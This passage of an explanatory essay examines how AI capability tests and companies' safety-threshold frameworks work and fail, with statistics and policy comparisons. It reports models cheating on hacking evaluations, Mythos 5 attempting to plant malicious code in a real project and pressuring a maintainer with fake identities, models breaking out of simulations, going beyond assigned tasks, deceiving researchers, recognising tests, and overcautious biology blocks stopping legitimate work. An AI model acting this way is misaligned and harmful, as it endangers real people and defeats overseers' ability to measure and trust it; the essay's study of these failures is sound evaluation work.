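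High scores can also come from cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The shared tests of the 1990s also rewarded tricks, but researchers came up with those. Testers now have to read records of what the model did to tell whether it solved the problem.

### Once or every time

A model that can do something once may not do it reliably, and an average score can hide the difference. GPT-5.5's 71 per cent on CAISI's hacking test could mean that it always solves about seven tasks in ten and never solves the rest, or that it has about a seven-in-ten chance of solving each task.

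Whether the peak or the reliable level matters more depends on why someone is testing. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $k$ independent attempts, then

$$P(\text{at least once})=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad P(\text{every time})=p^k$$

AISI is right to measure the best a model can do when it tests for danger, because a single success may be enough for a criminal. A model that breaks into a computer on 10 per cent of attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. But AISI's results are a poor guide for a government department that wants to hand work over to a model, because the department needs consistent results. A model that handles 90 per cent of benefit claims correctly has only a 35 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right.

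In DARPA's 2005 qualifying event, too, most of the vehicles that finished one run failed to finish all three. Repeating a test is much easier now because testers don't have to recover stranded vehicles.

### The July 2026 incident

The older tests could embarrass a contractor or waste money, but they seldom put outsiders at risk. To compare two simulated computer networks that it used to test hacking, AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times in July 2026. Each model had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the models open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

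AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in ten of the runs the models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the person whose approval it needed. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

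Seven months earlier, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) had announced AISI's first report on trends in AI with the reassurance that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. This may well have been true of the models tested by then.

The incident is good evidence that a model can behave this way, but not of how often it would. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Some tasks were also misconfigured, which led the model to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond the task's limits to succeed. AISI points out that misconfiguration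 can't be the whole explanation, because some models did the same when they had all the instructions they needed.

AISI was not the only tester to make this kind of mistake. In four other incidents, Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation without internet access broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration.

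AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October it had tightened its control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them, and it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. It had also promised to check that the intended route to a solution works. Restricting internet access may cause tests to underestimate what a model can do, because a real attacker can use the whole internet.

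### When the model recognises the test

To find out how common this behaviour was, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. The researchers also read the models' written reasoning to see how often a model wrote that its tool results were fabricated, as they were in these simulations.

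| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

A speech recogniser could not tell whether it was being tested, but these models sometimes can, which can distort the results. A model may attack more than it would in normal use if it thinks nothing is real, or less if it suspects that its good behaviour is being tested. Mythos 5 expressed that second suspicion in only 2 per cent of runs. Anthropic's newer models expressed it much more often and attacked much less, so AISI could not tell whether they were better behaved or just better at spotting the test.

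Suppose a model suspects a test in 80 per cent of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10 per cent of the others. Testers will record an attack rate of 2 per cent. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, its attack rate there could be close to 10 per cent. More runs would make the testers' estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Testers could count only the runs in which the model states no suspicion, but it may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

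The two zeros in the table are also less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is more reassuring, but it is one of the newer models that often suspect they are being tested.

Asking a model questions cannot replace testing what it does, because its answers may not match its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July run at the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, using simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person it was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the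 task, it attacked in every run they observed. Even after they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

AISI cannot yet fully stop models from recognising tests. It left GPT-6 Astra out of the recreated July run because the model so often noticed the simulation. It is working on more realistic simulations, but these may be difficult to build. In April 2026 an AI agent in a closed test environment identified AISI by name, even though AISI had tried to hide where the agent was. For now AISI advises testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model states that its surroundings are simulated. This is sensible because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated in July.

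### Independence and publication

ALPAC and Lighthill both faced complaints about who was judging whom, and similar complaints apply today. Anthropic assessed its own model, and AISI investigated its own incident, though it has agreed to share the records with METR, an independent testing organisation. AISI also depends on the companies for access, which gives it a reason not to upset them. There is little sign that this has softened its published work, which in September and October 2026 included unflattering reports on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

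The American centre's position is weaker. In November 2026, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version of the story (2026) describes the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The White House had also not released its testing framework when CBS News covered it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

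In the 1990s NIST published its speech results, so outsiders could check and dispute the scoring. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation came close to that standard. It disclosed its task limits, its formula and the gaps in its data, and promised a fuller account of the method. If CAISI now tests models without publishing the results, outsiders can't tell whether it still uses the hidden tasks and common rules that made its earlier work credible.

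## What can go wrong when a safety rule depends on a measured threshold?

Government testers mostly advise, while the companies that build the most capable models still make most of the decisions about training and releasing them. Several of these companies have published *safety frameworks* that describe how they will make those decisions. A framework ties precautions such as tighter security or a delayed release to *thresholds*, which are levels of capability that the company considers dangerous without those precautions. A wrong measurement can therefore lead a company to release a dangerous model or withhold a harmless one that people could use.

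### From a danger to an action

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns the danger that more people will become able to make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make them. Nobody can test this directly without making a weapon, so testers use substitutes such as written questions, harmless laboratory work and experts' ratings of written plans. If Anthropic concludes from such evidence that a model has reached the threshold, it applies safeguards, including filters that block certain conversations and protection against theft of the model.

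A safety rule that depends on a measured threshold can fail at every step. The company may not have thought of the danger, the threshold may be in the wrong place, the test used as a proxy for the danger may measure something else, or the safeguards may not work.

The table compares the frameworks of three leading companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
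| Levels | One threshold for each of four dangers | "High" and "Critical" in three areas | Critical capability levels, plus "tracked" levels in some areas |
| Main response | Planned safeguards for each threshold | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards, some of them before a model reaches the level |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Mostly internal judgement |

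OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls a capability High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. A Critical model needs safeguards even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because someone could steal it or it could misbehave inside the company. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, which gives some protection if a test is late or wrong. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the April update an improvement but criticises the lack of outside accountability.

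The frameworks are much vaguer about tests than about dangers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, points out that the framework does not describe OpenAI's capability tests in any detail. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument, based on the available evidence, that their models are safe.

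Under its earlier, stricter policy from 2025, Anthropic could release a model only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. In February 2026, the company separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and declined to promise the second on its own. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but Anthropic now commits to less when a model crosses a threshold.

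### Counting computation instead

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a threshold that is easier to measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 (2025) applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers of these models must publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million, but they can choose their own capability thresholds.

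A common rule of thumb for the number of operations $C$ is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 400 billion such values and 15 trillion tokens takes about $3.6\times10^{25}$ operations, so it is over the European line and well under the Californian one.

A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training begins, without having to find out how well the model can perform. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs $10^{25}$ operations today would need about $1.1\times10^{24}$ in two years and would fall below the threshold. The European Commission can add models below the threshold, and developers above it can argue that their models pose no systemic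 risk, so Europe uses the threshold to choose which models to examine more closely. A crude measure is reasonable for that purpose, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

### Twenty tasks and a pass mark

Capability tests are closer to the danger but much noisier. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model can complete at least 50 per cent of a certain kind of hacking task, and it tests the model on 20 of them. The model's true success rate is 60 per cent, so it should trigger the rule. It escapes if it completes nine tasks or fewer, and the chance of that is

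$$P(X\le 9)=\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{20}{k}0.6^k\,0.4^{20-k}\approx 0.13$$

So about one time in eight, the company will conclude that the model is below the threshold when it is well above it.

The company could use more tasks, or it could act at a lower score, say 40 per cent, while still treating 50 per cent as the dangerous level. The next table shows the effects of both changes. A "miss" is a model with a true rate of 60 per cent that does not trigger the rule, and a "false alarm" is a model with a true rate of 40 per cent that does.

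| Tasks | Miss, acting at 50% | False alarm, acting at 50% | Miss, acting at 40% | False alarm, acting at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 24% | 2% | 58% |
| 50 | 6% | 10% | 0.1% | 55% |
| 100 | 2% | 3% | Under 0.01% | 54% |

More tasks reduce both errors if the company acts at 50 per cent. The safety margin reduces misses even with 20 tasks, but it also makes the company needlessly restrict more than half of the models whose true rate is 40 per cent. More tasks don't help much with that, because those models' true rate is exactly the new threshold.

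These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If the 20 tasks are really four problems in five slightly different versions each, the test is much less informative than it looks. More tasks can even make things worse if the testers get less out of the model than an attacker would, because the larger test gives a more precise estimate of a success rate that is too low. Suppose poor prompting lowers the model's success rate from 60 to 45 per cent. The model would then score below 50 per cent on 59 per cent of 20-task tests and 82 per cent of 100-task tests.

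Companies have also found it hard to work out how big a margin they have. Anthropic's original policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that tests should give warning while models would still need a sixfold increase in scale to become dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It relied on rough predictions instead and judged the extra risk minimal. A margin written into a rule, such as ten percentage points, is useful only if someone knows how quickly the next model could use it up.

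### The biology decision

Anthropic has a higher threshold, CB-2, for help with *novel* chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 put the model below this threshold, though "with some uncertainty". In November the company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

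The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November decision but not with the way Anthropic had reached it. He quotes the main results of an exercise in which people had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario involving either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare earths:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5.
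- Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without the model.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often misjudged how new an idea was, or cited research that was only superficially relevant.

The time saved had risen by nearly 80 per cent, while feasibility was still low. Low feasibility is a good reason to think the model cannot replace a rare specialist, so the decision looks right. But Mowshowitz wanted to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". If nobody names a number beforehand, each new model can be a little better than the last without any of them clearly crossing the threshold.

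The participants' opinions are also weak evidence, because people are not very good at guessing what they would have managed without help. A randomised trial avoids this problem by withholding the help from some participants. AI models were doing well on written biology tests, but nobody knew whether that would help a beginner do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with AI models or with only the internet on tasks resembling those involved in making a virus.

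Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, or about four people and five people. The difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that a high test score may not mean much practical help, but it doesn't show that AI gave no help. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a trial this size would have failed to detect a real doubling of the completion rate roughly 70 per cent of the time. The trial tested beginners and mid-2025 models, so it has little bearing on whether a late-2026 model can replace a specialist.

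Carroll's ratings for ALPAC may have understated how useful machine translations were. A company that relied only on written biology tests would instead overestimate how much practical help its model gives. That error is safer, but it can lead the company to block legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 because they were stopping too much legitimate work.

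### A threshold of two

One way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI to double the rate at which the company's models improve. The policy gives the example of a field where better methods and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold advance in a year. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, which is a $9^2$ or 81-fold advance.

In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's own example, a factor of two produces an 81-fold advance and a factor of 1.97 produces a 76-fold one, a difference that no one could reliably measure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic also called it plausible, in the unredacted report,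 that the true factor was above two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's own estimate, reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that by October Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With the same ninefold baseline, that range corresponds to an advance of between 17-fold and 729-fold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

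On 9 November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 by itself did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both can be true, since the first statement is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall progress. He also defends the use of forecasts, on the grounds that by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already finished.

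That is a good argument, and acting early is the cautious choice, but outsiders can't check a forecast they can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. If so, publishing the evidence for the threshold could add to the danger the threshold is meant to control, but if the evidence is withheld, the public has to trust the company or its reviewer.

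### Two OpenAI decisions

OpenAI handled uncertainty differently in August 2026. Tests of its upcoming model, Astra, did not clearly show that it had reached the Critical level for hacking, but OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that level. OpenAI therefore expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This approach requires precautions until there is evidence that the model is safe, which has much the same effect as a lower action line in the hacking example.

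The rule kept Astra off the market only briefly. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra in early September, officially rated it Critical, and limited access to its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Whether four weeks were enough depends on how good the safeguards are, which the threshold cannot measure.

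Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026)). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) summarises press reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI was judging what the model tended to do rather than what it was able to do. A bad result on such a test is fairly convincing, since a model has little reason to fake misconduct, but a good result may only mean that the model recognised the test. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is therefore easier to trust than the decision to release its successor, GPT-6.2, in November.

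Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and that both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. The decision is therefore evidence that a company will sometimes enforce a safety standard against its own commercial interest. But "didn't quite meet the bar" includes no score or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was or whether the same bar applied to the next version.

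### Old lessons and new bills

Before anyone tests a model, a company could publish the tasks' general design, the permitted effort and the score that triggers action, to avoid a dispute like the one over DARPA's 1976 speech tests. Safety frameworks mostly fall short of this. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to both the AI research and novel-weapons thresholds since the previous report. Some changes were clear improvements. In April, for example, the company clarified that "doubling" referred to progress and not to researchers' productivity. But a company that keeps changing its thresholds should at least publish how its latest model would have measured against the old ones.

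Testers also need to state how hard the tasks are, which DARPA failed to do in its 1971 speech targets. "Completes half the hacking tasks" means little unless readers know how long the tasks take a skilled person and whether anyone is defending the system. The definition of CB-2 does include a point of comparison, the rare human specialist, but converting a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 into a fraction of a specialist still takes judgement.

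NIST scored the speech tests of the 1990s, but today's developers mostly test their own models. If Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted risk report on models that have crossed its AI research threshold, it promises at least one outside review. It bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. That helps, but a reviewer who reads the company's evidence is less independent than one who runs the tests.

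Someone also has to decide what to do when the evidence is mixed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers are creating anyway.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None is law, but each would change who decides by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department, setting up evaluations and letting the government block dangerous models.

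| Proposal | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for some unintended harm |

All three would address the separation of tester and builder, and the SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Unlike Britain's testers, evaluators with a legal right to be on a company's premises would not depend on its goodwill. They might grow sympathetic to the people they work beside, a familiar problem with bank inspectors, but agencies can rotate staff.

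The MONITOR Act gives the clearest answer on what to do when evidence is mixed. While officials argue about a borderline result, a model stays off the market if its developer needs approval, but goes on sale if the government only has the power to block it. When the result is a factor of 1.97 against a threshold of two, that default could matter more than the quality of the test.

A bill can set up evaluations without specifying the protocol or how hard the tasks are. Whichever bill passed, the regulator would have to settle both before seeing a model's results, or it would repeat the dispute of 1976 with more at stake. It would also have to work quickly, because OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 in about two months, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

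### Are thresholds the right kind of rule?

The main argument for thresholds is that people are bad at stopping once they have a finished product and a release date. A threshold set beforehand makes it more embarrassing to carry on. Anthropic considers this "forcing function" a past success of its policy, and OpenAI's response to Astra in August is a good example. Thresholds also save effort, because a developer doesn't need the heaviest precautions for a model that can't do anything dangerous.

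In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz raises a more basic objection than the one about biology tests. He criticises OpenAI for covering only specific, named dangers that it can measure. A model could cause harm in a way that no one listed, or through many small failures that never show up on any one test. He is right that a list of thresholds can't cover these cases, which is a reason to add other rules while keeping the existing tests.

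Other rules are possible. A developer could have to present a general case that its model is safe, which is close to what Anthropic now recommends for the industry. This would let evaluators consider evidence that doesn't fit a score, but Anthropic warns that people may have very different ideas of a good case. Liability would make companies pay for harm whether or not a test had predicted it, but a company can't pay for a large enough catastrophe. Anthropic also plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A limit on pace would not depend on naming every danger, but someone would still have to measure the pace, and the dispute over 1.97 shows how hard that is.

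### Where the comparison with research funding fails

DARPA-funded researchers wanted high scores because these helped them keep their grants. A developer may want a *low* score on a test of dangerous abilities, since a high one brings costs and delays. The old safeguards mostly protected funders from exaggerated results, such as those based on hand-picked sentences or easy grammars. Modern testers also have to watch for too little effort in testing, which is harder to spot because a half-hearted test produces much the same results as a weak model.

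Developers do not always want low scores, however, because they also advertise their models' abilities to customers and investors. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". A regulator could compare a company's sales claims with the danger test results it reports. If the company advertises a model as brilliant at finding flaws in customers' software but reports mediocre hacking scores, the regulator should ask why.

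The costs of error differ too. ALPAC's pessimism may have cost the agencies a useful research programme, but a false negative in a danger test could let a model help someone kill a large number of people. Suppose safeguards cost $C$, a dangerous model released without them would do harm worth $H$, and $p$ is the probability that the model is dangerous. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever

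$$p>\frac{C}{H}$$

If the harm would be 100 times the cost of acting, a company should act when there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. The same reasoning would not justify renewing every research grant with a 1 per cent chance of success, unless the payoff were similarly large relative to the grant. A funder that ended a programme by mistake could also restart it, as DARPA did with speech research in 1984, whereas nobody can recall a model once its files are freely available for download.
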